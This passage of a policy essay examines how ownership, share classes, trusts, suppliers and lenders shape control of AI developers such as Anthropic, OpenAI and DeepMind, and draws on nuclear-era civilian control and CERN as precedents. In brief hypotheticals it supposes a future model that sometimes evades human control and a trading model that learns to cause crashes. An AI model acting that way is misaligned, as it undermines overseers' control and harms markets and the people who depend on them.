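DeepMind sought a similar separation after Google bought it in 2014. Google agreed at the time to set up an ethics board, though it never disclosed the members. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, so that no single corporation would control the powerful AI they hoped to build. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

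Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and covered its losses, so it had no need to agree to a legal structure that limited its control. DeepMind's researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they would have lost access to Google's computers. Founders have far more bargaining power before they take an investor's money, because they can still choose a different investor. DeepMind never got such a structure, so nobody could test whether it would work.

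### Anthropic's five classes of shares

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and had seen its early structure. They wrote most of Anthropic's own protections before the public could buy shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US companies make before they list, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
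|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, with a single share | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
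| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with a single share | No |

Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. If Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and regain their votes.

The founders' special share is recent. The first of the filing's seven drafts had no such share and left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's comparison of the drafts. In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its stated reason is that the seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

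The change also ended investors' power to fill a board seat on their own. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that shortly before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors. They had chosen Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. She was still a director when Anthropic filed to go public, but under the new rules the founders can decide who fills any seat that the trust doesn't control.

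### Counting the votes

The number of votes carried by the founders' special share adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total. If Class A holders can cast 1,000 votes, the special share counts for about 1,004. If Anthropic issues enough new stock to raise the Class A votes to 2,000, it counts for about 2,008. New stock therefore dilutes the votes of other shareholders but not those of the founders.

An investor who bought 20% of the Class A shares would have 20% of 49.9%, or about 10% of general votes. Libnanews's summary of the final prospectus also gives 50.1% for the special share, so this calculation still held on the day of the listing.

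The founders also own Class A shares. According to Financial Express, each has about 3.2% of that class after selling some in the offering, which gives each founder 1.6% of general votes, or 11.2% for all seven. Adding the special share brings the founders to about 61%, leaving less than 39% for everyone else. The final prospectus also combines the two kinds of holding, but the founders don't have to vote their own shares the same way, so they have 61% only when all seven agree.

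The founders' stake in the company itself is much smaller, at roughly a tenth. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's charitable fund make up about 5% of the company, which implies around 17 billion shares in all, and the founders have nearly 1.7 billion.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the recipients voted those shares as they liked, the founders' share of the vote would fall from 61% to about 52%, still a majority. The drop may be smaller, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, already holds permanent rights to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity.

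Amodei and the other six founders each have one vote on how to use the special share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can decide. Those four might own only about 6% of the company. If the founders can't reach a majority, perhaps because one abstains and the others split evenly, the special share generally follows the way Class A holders voted. The investor with 20% of Class A would then count for 20% of the result instead of 10%. Legal 500's columnist, who has taken companies public, admired this rule. It is sensible because it gives the founders a reason to settle their disagreements rather than leave the decision to public shareholders.

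Together, these rules make it nearly impossible to take over the company through the stock market if most of the founders object. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could hinder an unwanted merger, an offer to buy out shareholders or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

### What the trust can and can't do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. If the trustees believed that the chief executive was about to release a dangerous model, they couldn't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But they could press the directors they elected to stop the release or replace him. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, whose four votes out of seven would be enough to do either.

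The trustees would need to know about the release in time. According to loops, Anthropic has to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust has seldom had all four of its directors in place. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, but Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, resigned in May, and the trust hadn't replaced him by early October. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it hadn't, although it had the right to choose a majority. Under the rules at the time, Amodei could break most ties.

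The trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can have one. Narasimhan has about 176,000 shares. The trust also chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and a charitable fund he set up said it might buy up to $300 million of stock in the offering. Neither arrangement is improper, but a director with shares has a reason to care about their price.

The trust doesn't try to exclude people with military connections either. In October 2026 it had four trustees and one empty seat. One trustee was Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and another was the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. The other two were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity.

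Other people can also overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares probably exist for this purpose, since they give their holders no money and a vote on only a few matters.

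At OpenAI, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal part in a similar decision. This helps protect the trust from outside investors, who can't dismantle it without the insiders. It offers less protection if the trustees ever try to hold back a profitable model, because Anthropic's employees also own stock and might side with the founders out of the same mixture of loyalty and financial interest that moved OpenAI's staff.

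### What happens when the founders leave

The special share has no expiry date, but the founders can lose it. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three of the seven remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. The founders' control could therefore last about 18 months after their number in the LLC falls below three.

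Before that point, with three founders left, a majority of two could direct 50.1% of general votes. They wouldn't need much stock, because a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say, according to Lichtenberg.

Once the special share is gone, Class A holders alone will decide general votes. An investor with 20% of the class will have 20% of the votes. The trust will still choose a majority of the board, though, so this investor could at most help elect a minority.

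Anthropic has planned another obstacle for that period. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company's directors will divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. If the trust had also lost its special share by then, a hostile investor would still need to win two annual elections to replace most of the board. Companies once widely used this arrangement against takeovers. Most large American ones have dropped it because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, but that effect suits Anthropic.

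Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. The trust will certainly matter more then, because no group of insiders will be able to outvote everyone else. The current trustees will probably have left too, and since trustees elect their own successors, nobody can know what kind of people will be in charge.

### Do boards and trusts give way under pressure?

Critics think such bodies yield whenever enough money is at stake. OpenAI's directors lost to a company that had no votes, and the profit caps disappeared once investors wanted ordinary stock. After Altman's return, the *New York Times* concluded that "AI belongs to the capitalists now", as quoted in TIME. Anthropic has also kept important documents private. In October, loops complained that neither the trust's founding agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, although the founding agreement presumably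 contains the rules for dissolving the trust and the voting agreement might restrict whom it can elect. Mowshowitz objects more to the trustees than to the rules. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told everyone who asked that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. But the people asking were investors and customers, presumably worried that a board might suddenly dismiss a successful chief executive. Someone who wants to keep investors from taking control worries instead that a board with good reason to dismiss a chief executive won't be able to. A structure that makes surprise dismissals less likely reassures investors but may also make justified dismissals harder.

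Legal structures like these can be useful without withstanding every kind of pressure. Without OpenAI's nonprofit, the attorneys general would have had no charity to protect in 2025, and investors would probably have got an ordinary company. Anthropic says it kept ways to undo its own arrangements to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is also reasonable, because trustees who answered to nobody could do a lot of damage if they were foolish or fell under someone's influence.

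The critics are probably right about the trust, at least for now. It hasn't had to fight the founders in public, and it would start one at a disadvantage. The critics are less persuasive about the founders' special share. OpenAI's directors in 2023 were mostly outsiders who could not run the company without its staff. Anthropic's founders run the company themselves, and employees would find it much harder to replace them. An investor who wants to change Anthropic's course can't buy the votes and has to persuade at least four of the seven founders, although a falling share price or a supplier's demands might help.

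## How do financiers gain influence without votes?

Anthropic's founders can outvote all its other shareholders, but the company still needs other people's money and chips. This gives investors, lenders and suppliers influence, and they have more of it when the company urgently needs what they offer and can't get it elsewhere.

### What Anthropic owes and what it has

In an updated filing on 2 November 2026, shortly before its listing, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for chips and data centres. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within a year of 30 September, according to The Tech Portal, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

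The stock market offering on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares. A group of chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September | 131.8 |
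| Anthropic's share of the offering, before fees | 79.4 |
| Private placement | 26.0 |
| **Total available** | **237.2** |
| Commitments due within a year | 69.8 |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | 447.5 |
| All commitments | 895.4 |

Anthropic can therefore pay the first year's commitments more than three times over. But it needs another $210 billion by the end of 2030 and about $658 billion in all, which has to come from customers, new shares or loans.

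Customers might provide all of the money. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $68 billion a year. The commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and the company also has to pay staff and other costs. But Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). If the forecast is right, Anthropic might never need investors again, but if revenue reaches only half that level, it will have to keep asking them for money.

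The total could also change. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of it comes from agreements that someone has the right to end or that depend on conditions, such as suppliers obtaining finance and permits. Without those agreements, Anthropic's commitments would be about $682 billion, still far more than it has. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* confirms that the total excludes these agreements.

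For now, Anthropic isn't short of money. Mowshowitz points out that it has spent very little of what it has raised and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. An investor who made demands in November 2026 would have had little to threaten it with. The same investor could have much more influence in 2029 if revenue has disappointed and the payments are still due.

### Suppliers who own shares

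Anthropic has to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by April 2036. If it uses less computing than it promised to buy, it must still pay the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It can cancel these deals only if the supplier seriously breaches them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Such contracts secure a supply of computing, but Anthropic can't threaten to take that business elsewhere when Google or Amazon wants something.

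Both suppliers are also large shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Google's parent, Alphabet, also took part in the private placement, along with AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Some investors worry that these deals are circular, because a supplier's investment comes back to it as revenue.

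An investor can also gain influence by paying in stages, because a developer that wants the later payments has a reason to meet the milestones attached to them, even if its board disagrees with them. In April 2026 Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic, of which up to $20 billion depends on milestones, according to Inter Capital's *meet the father of claude*. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

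Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, which told investors that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that Anthropic said in an earlier draft of its prospectus that they had been unwilling to provide all the computing capacity it needed. This is good evidence that a supplier can hold a developer back without a vote, although the suppliers may have been short of chips. Infobae reports that when demand exceeded Anthropic's contracted capacity, the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs much more than computing under long contracts.

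Competition regulators have disagreed about how much influence such partnerships bring. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had gained rights to be consulted by OpenAI or Anthropic, some control rights, and access to sensitive information. But Britain's competition authority had concluded two months earlier that Google hadn't acquired material influence over Anthropic. Both regulators examined partnerships much smaller than Anthropic's current ones.

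### Loan conditions

Lenders often write conditions into a loan, so that a borrower who misses a target pays more interest or has to repay early. Broadcom, which makes Google's specialised AI chips, agreed to terms like this with Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Broadcom may then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

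If Anthropic issued $10 billion of these notes, it would owe $900 million a year in interest, or $1.3 billion if it missed the conditions. Broadcom could also exchange the $10 billion for shares worth about $11.8 billion. Anthropic could easily afford this today, but it would probably miss the conditions when sales were weak and its share price was low, so it would have to issue many more shares. The conditions presumably make no exception for revenue that Anthropic gives up for safety.

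Banks are also financing the chips themselves. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone have arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

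The lenders could take the chips back, but they might prefer to renegotiate, because fewer companies can use Google's chips than Nvidia's. The size of the debt also gives the borrower some leverage.

Anthropic says that raising money from the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. This is plausible, because small shareholders don't press it to buy chips from them. But Amodei has said he would like to use debt and hopes the company will become investment grade, meaning that rating agencies consider it fairly safe to lend to. The agencies favor steady income, so a long and expensive pause could raise the company's borrowing costs.

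### Staff paid in shares, and a daily share price

Investors revalued Anthropic mainly when it raised money before the listing, but now they do so every trading day. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure*, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17. The closing price was 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price.

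Shareholders who can't win a vote can still sell their shares. If selling lowers the price, Anthropic has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Raising $26 billion takes about 313 million shares at $83 each, but 520 million at $50.

A falling share price also cuts the value of employees' pay and makes it easier for rivals to hire them. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, while most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. A researcher who wants to delay a release may therefore have to persuade colleagues who are about to sell shares.

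The founders have even more at stake. Each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them around $1.8 billion on paper. Their pledge to give away 80% of their equity weakens their motive to protect the price, although they may care how much the recipients get.

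Some shareholders put much less pressure on the company. The Korea Times cites an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds hold whatever is in their index, so they won't sell just because Anthropic delays a model.

### What would test Amodei's promise

After the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

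The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic has already delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. That is some evidence for the promise, but Anthropic made the delay before the listing, when it had plenty of cash. Mowshowitz is more sceptical. He thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety and shows that it won't slow down alone.

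A harder test would be a long delay while rivals kept releasing models. Suppose Anthropic finds in 2028 that its best model sometimes evades human control, and needs six months to fix the problem. At the average rate, the company would owe about $58 billion for computing in that time. Customers might switch to a rival, and Anthropic might miss the revenue conditions on Broadcom's notes. If it still held the model back, Amodei's promise would be much more credible.

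The delay might cost less than this suggests, because Anthropic could use some of the idle training capacity to sell more of its existing models. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the company says customers want more than it can supply.

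Outsiders might not notice if Anthropic gave in to pressure. The company decides for itself how much confidence is enough, so it could lower its standard without openly breaking the promise.

### Hedge funds and states as owners

DeepSeek avoided most of this pressure for years because the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for it. High-Flyer had bought thousands of AI chips for its own research before it launched DeepSeek in 2023, and its profits let DeepSeek operate without selling shares. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, said in a 2024 interview that the problem was US restrictions on chip exports and had never been money. A ban on financial owners would have removed the owner that let DeepSeek do research and publish its models without outside investors, though it would also have reduced Liang's power.

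Sovereign wealth funds own shares in American developers too. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. So did Singapore's fund GIC, Blackstone and the trading firm Jane Street. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI.

Amodei had earlier worried about taking money from authoritarian countries. In a July 2025 memo to employees, which *Wired* obtained, he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also recognised that potential investors in future rounds could gain some soft power over the company. His answer was to take purely financial investments and refuse if the investors asked for anything more, which is easier to do when other investors are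 waiting.

Anthropic had been stricter in 2024, when the administrators of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold its Anthropic shares to repay creditors. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in 2022. The administrators sold the stake, then about 8% of the company, for about $1.3 billion. CNBC reported that Anthropic's founders ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds but didn't plan to object to other sovereign funds. An investment company linked to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, became the largest buyer in the first sale.

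The FTX shares had no votes, so the founders must have objected to something other than voting power, perhaps access to information or a share of the profits. The founders now have much less say over who becomes a shareholder, because any fund can buy Anthropic's ordinary shares on Nasdaq unless the law prohibits it.

### Banks as early users

JPMorganChase got early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in software, the clearest case of a bank using a restricted model in 2026. The bank had also helped provide a $2.5 billion credit line to Anthropic and a $4 billion one to OpenAI, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*. Nothing suggests that it got access because of the loans, and a large bank is an obvious target for hackers, but small banks that run similar software had to wait for access.

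Early access could also give a bank an unfair advantage in trading. If the model finds a serious flaw in a listed company's product, the bank knows something that could lower that company's share price and would have to keep it from its traders.

Financial supervisors mostly worry about many firms using similar AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models could all buy or sell at once and make a crash worse. A model might also learn that crashes are profitable and act to cause them. In lending, a weakness in a widely used model could make many banks misjudge the same risk and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together supervisors from many countries, had raised similar concerns in 2024 about correlated markets and reliance on a few suppliers, and recommended closer monitoring rather than a ban.

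### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in a 2020 report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. An AI developer that adopts the clause promises to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The report measures such profits against the output of the world economy.

A developer could promise to give away half of its annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $100 trillion, the threshold would be $1 trillion, and a company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would give away $250 billion. Investors would have somewhat less reason to race for extreme profits, and the public would get some of the money.

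The clause would do nothing about financial pressure before then. No company has ever made $1 trillion in a year, and Anthropic's investors have influence partly because the company may earn too little. The clause also would not change shareholders' votes or lenders' conditions, and whoever distributed the money would gain considerable power.

### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, and the president can block these investments. A 2018 law lets the committee review even a small stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. In February 2025 President Trump called for wider powers to keep foreign adversaries out of sensitive technologies, especially AI,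 and for faster approval of investors from allied countries.

Foreign investment reviews could stop a Chinese state fund from joining OpenAI's board. They would usually miss a fund that takes a small passive stake and hints that it might invest more later. They also don't cover American banks and hedge funds.

The United States also restricts outbound investment. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain powerful AI systems. The rules can keep American financiers out of a Chinese developer, but they don't stop Chinese financiers from investing in it.

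### Separating AI from its suppliers

American law generally stops a company that controls a bank from also controlling an ordinary business. Otherwise the bank could give its own businesses cheap loans and refuse to lend to their competitors. The Federal Reserve, which enforces the rule, considers business ties as well as votes when deciding who controls a company. For example, it generally presumes that an investor with 10% of a company's votes controls the company if business between them makes up at least 5% of the company's revenue or expenses.

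In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed a similar separation, in which regulators could stop a company that owns one layer of the AI industry, such as cloud computing, from also owning another, such as models. A strict version would force Google to choose between its cloud business and DeepMind. It could also stop cloud companies from taking large stakes in the developers they supply, but only if it counted non-voting shares, since Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares in Anthropic.

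The separation would do little about banks, hedge funds or a falling share price, because it targets suppliers. Developers would also lose some of their largest investors and would probably turn to banks and sovereign funds instead.

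## Did civilian control keep nuclear research from the armed forces?

In 1946 the US Congress took nuclear technology away from the Army and stopped private companies from owning the dangerous parts of it. No other law has come as close to excluding both soldiers and investors from a powerful technology. The law kept private owners out for eight years, but it did much less to keep out the armed forces, because the civilians who took over built thousands of nuclear weapons for them. By 1961 the armed forces held about 90% of the stockpile. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has had more success with its ban on military work, but its research never had much military use.

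### How the Army lost control

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It also helped to draft the first bill on postwar atomic energy, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have put all atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. The Truman administration and senior scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer supported it, according to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021). Under the bill, serving officers could have sat on the part-time board and held the two top administrative jobs, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

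Many of the project's other scientists objected. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they had put up with military control during the war but wanted to exchange research freely again. They particularly disliked the bill's penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking secrecy. Their campaign slowed the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon offered a replacement that put civilians in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, opposed it and thought it too weak on security, according to the Department of Energy.

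Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. The scientists got their civilian commission but not the openness they wanted. Under the final text, anyone who passed on atomic secrets to harm the United States could face life imprisonment or death, a harsher penalty than the one the scientists had opposed. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had been to Washington for a scientists' association, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

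The two bills may have been more alike than the campaign suggested. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that it was "not entirely true" that May-Johnson was a military bill.

### How the Act kept owners out

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval. Commissioners could not have any other job or business, so none of them could run a mining company or a bank while regulating uranium.

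The commission owned all fissile material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb. Anyone who already held fissile material had to give up ownership in return for compensation. Researchers and hospitals could get small amounts from the commission, but never enough for a weapon.

A patent could also have given a private owner some control, because it lets an inventor stop others from using an invention. Congress therefore abolished patents on anything useful only for making fissile material or nuclear weapons. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the commission.

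Companies could still earn money running the commission's plants under contract. They could also apply for a licence to use atomic energy commercially, but the commission had to report to Congress on the proposed kind of use and wait 90 days before granting one. It had to refuse, or attach conditions to, any licence that might help create a monopoly. These rules kept financiers out very effectively, because there was no plant, material or weapons patent for them to buy.

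### What the armed forces kept

The Act restricted the military much less. The War and Navy Departments appointed a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult about weapons and keep fully informed. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to either department's secretary, who could take the matter to the president. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who proposed the committee, said there shouldn't be "a single closed door" to it. A military officer also had to head the commission's division for military applications.

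The Army lost the power to run nuclear research but could still get what the research produced. The president could order the commission to give weapons to the armed forces, or let the forces make their own. Congress also required the commission to support research on military uses, among other subjects, and put defence ahead of the Act's other aims, which included public welfare and world peace.

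The military got a great deal from nuclear research under civilian control. In 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had enough fissile material for 13 bombs, none of them ready to use, according to Wellerstein. The commission's scientific advisers opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Truman ordered work on it a few months later. The stockpile held about 1,000 weapons when Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953 and about 18,000 when he left office in 1961.

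It is hard to say how much the commission did to keep the number of nuclear weapons below what the armed forces wanted. The Army's General James Gavin told Congress in the mid-1950s that his service alone needed 151,000 of them, according to the Department of Defense. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, thought the commission didn't need a major expansion of its plants.

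### Who held the bombs

At first the commission also kept the finished weapons. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, argued that the armed forces could be ready for war only if they had the bombs. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Wellerstein adds another reason from the journals of David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, who thought the military was far too eager to use the bombs.

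The civilians lost this argument slowly. The steps below come from Wellerstein, the Department of Defense, and a government paper that Belk, a White House aide, passed on in 1961 with his *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

| Date | What the president approved |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | Giving the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear material, for training |
| April 1951 | Sending a small number of complete weapons to Guam under military control |
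| June 1953 | Giving the military nuclear components for the assemblies it already held |
| April 1956 | Automatic transfer of all finished weapons if senior commanders declared a defence emergency |
| February 1959 | Military custody of all weapons at dispersed bases, including the most powerful |
| 1960–61 | Transfers that left the commission with less than 10% of the stockpile |

Some of the remaining civilian custody was mostly nominal. The Pentagon complained that even a well-disguised civilian custodian aboard a warship might reveal to an enemy that the ship carried nuclear weapons. In June 1956 the commission agreed that a military officer could act as its custodian.

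Wellerstein attributes the shift partly to the growing Soviet threat, which made speed more important, and partly to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal. Early bombs also had a removable nuclear core, which civilians could store separately, but later designs sealed the core inside. Wellerstein doesn't think this design change forced the shift, because designers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had been the government's main concern.

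The military still needed the president's authority to use the weapons it held. Eisenhower weakened this rule by authorising commanders in advance to use them in certain situations. But the principle that a civilian decides whether to use nuclear weapons has lasted much longer than civilian custody of them.

Those early years of civilian custody may still have been worthwhile. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to atomic strikes could have been disastrous during the crises with the Soviet Union and China. That can't be tested, but the commission held nearly all the weapons in the years when the Soviet Union was least able to retaliate, which is when an American general might have been most tempted to strike first.

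### How private owners returned

The US Congress let private owners back into the nuclear industry once nuclear power looked commercially promising. Its *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) allowed companies to own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fissile material for another ten years. The Act also kept the Military Liaison Committee.

Permission to own civilian reactors wasn't enough to attract investors, because an accident could cost a company more than any insurer would cover. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised public money for damage beyond what private insurance would pay. So financiers came to own reactors while the public took on part of the risk.

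The ban on private ownership was easy to maintain while there was little profit to be made. A similar ban on owning advanced AI would face commercial pressure from the start.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, while Congress was still working on McMahon's bill, the United States proposed to put nuclear technology under international control. Its representative at the United Nations was Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier. Under his plan, an international body would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, as Hatz (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. No country's army would then have had a bomb. Congress left room for such an agreement by providing that any part of the Atomic Energy Act that conflicted with a later treaty would lose its force.

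The Baruch Plan failed largely because of the order in which each side had to make concessions. The United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union, which had none, would have to accept inspectors and stop its own research. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Baruch also wanted to punish violators without letting any country veto the punishment.

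Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also cites, attribute the plan's failure to the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics as well. The Atomic Energy Act probably made agreement harder. Seven weeks after Baruch presented his plan, it barred the United States from sharing even industrial nuclear knowledge with other countries until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

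Those objections were reasonable from the Soviet side, whatever Stalin's other motives. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze that leaves its rival ahead. The same problem would arise if the United States proposed international control of AI while its own developers were ahead.

### Why CERN's military clause has held

Twelve European governments founded CERN in the early 1950s. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2025), printed the same clause when the country ratified the convention.

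CERN seems to enforce the clause. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, describes two cases in Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*. In one, a promising meeting with a foreign research group ended early after the group mentioned its work on military lasers. In the other, CERN turned down an institute after finding that it worked on ballistic missiles. CERN works with some institutes that also do military research, but only with their civilian staff, and a fence has to separate them from the military researchers. Ellis admits that CERN can't easily check what each of its roughly 12,000 outside researchers does.

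The founders also gave CERN equipment that armies had little use for. Krige writes in *CERN's early history revisited* that the French were promoting a laboratory with a nuclear reactor, which can make plutonium. The American physicist I. I. Rabi wanted to suggest that the United States wouldn't look favourably on such a laboratory, because it would exclude West Germany. CERN therefore got only particle accelerators, of a kind used mainly to study what matter is made of.

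CERN's clause on military work hardly limited governments, since those that wanted nuclear weapons could develop them elsewhere. France's atomic energy agency, for example, has its own military division. The duty to publish also makes CERN a poor place for secret work. An article in CERN Courier presents this openness as a deliberate response to the secrecy that military research had imposed on physics. The clause stops armies from directing CERN's research, but they can still use the results because CERN publishes them.

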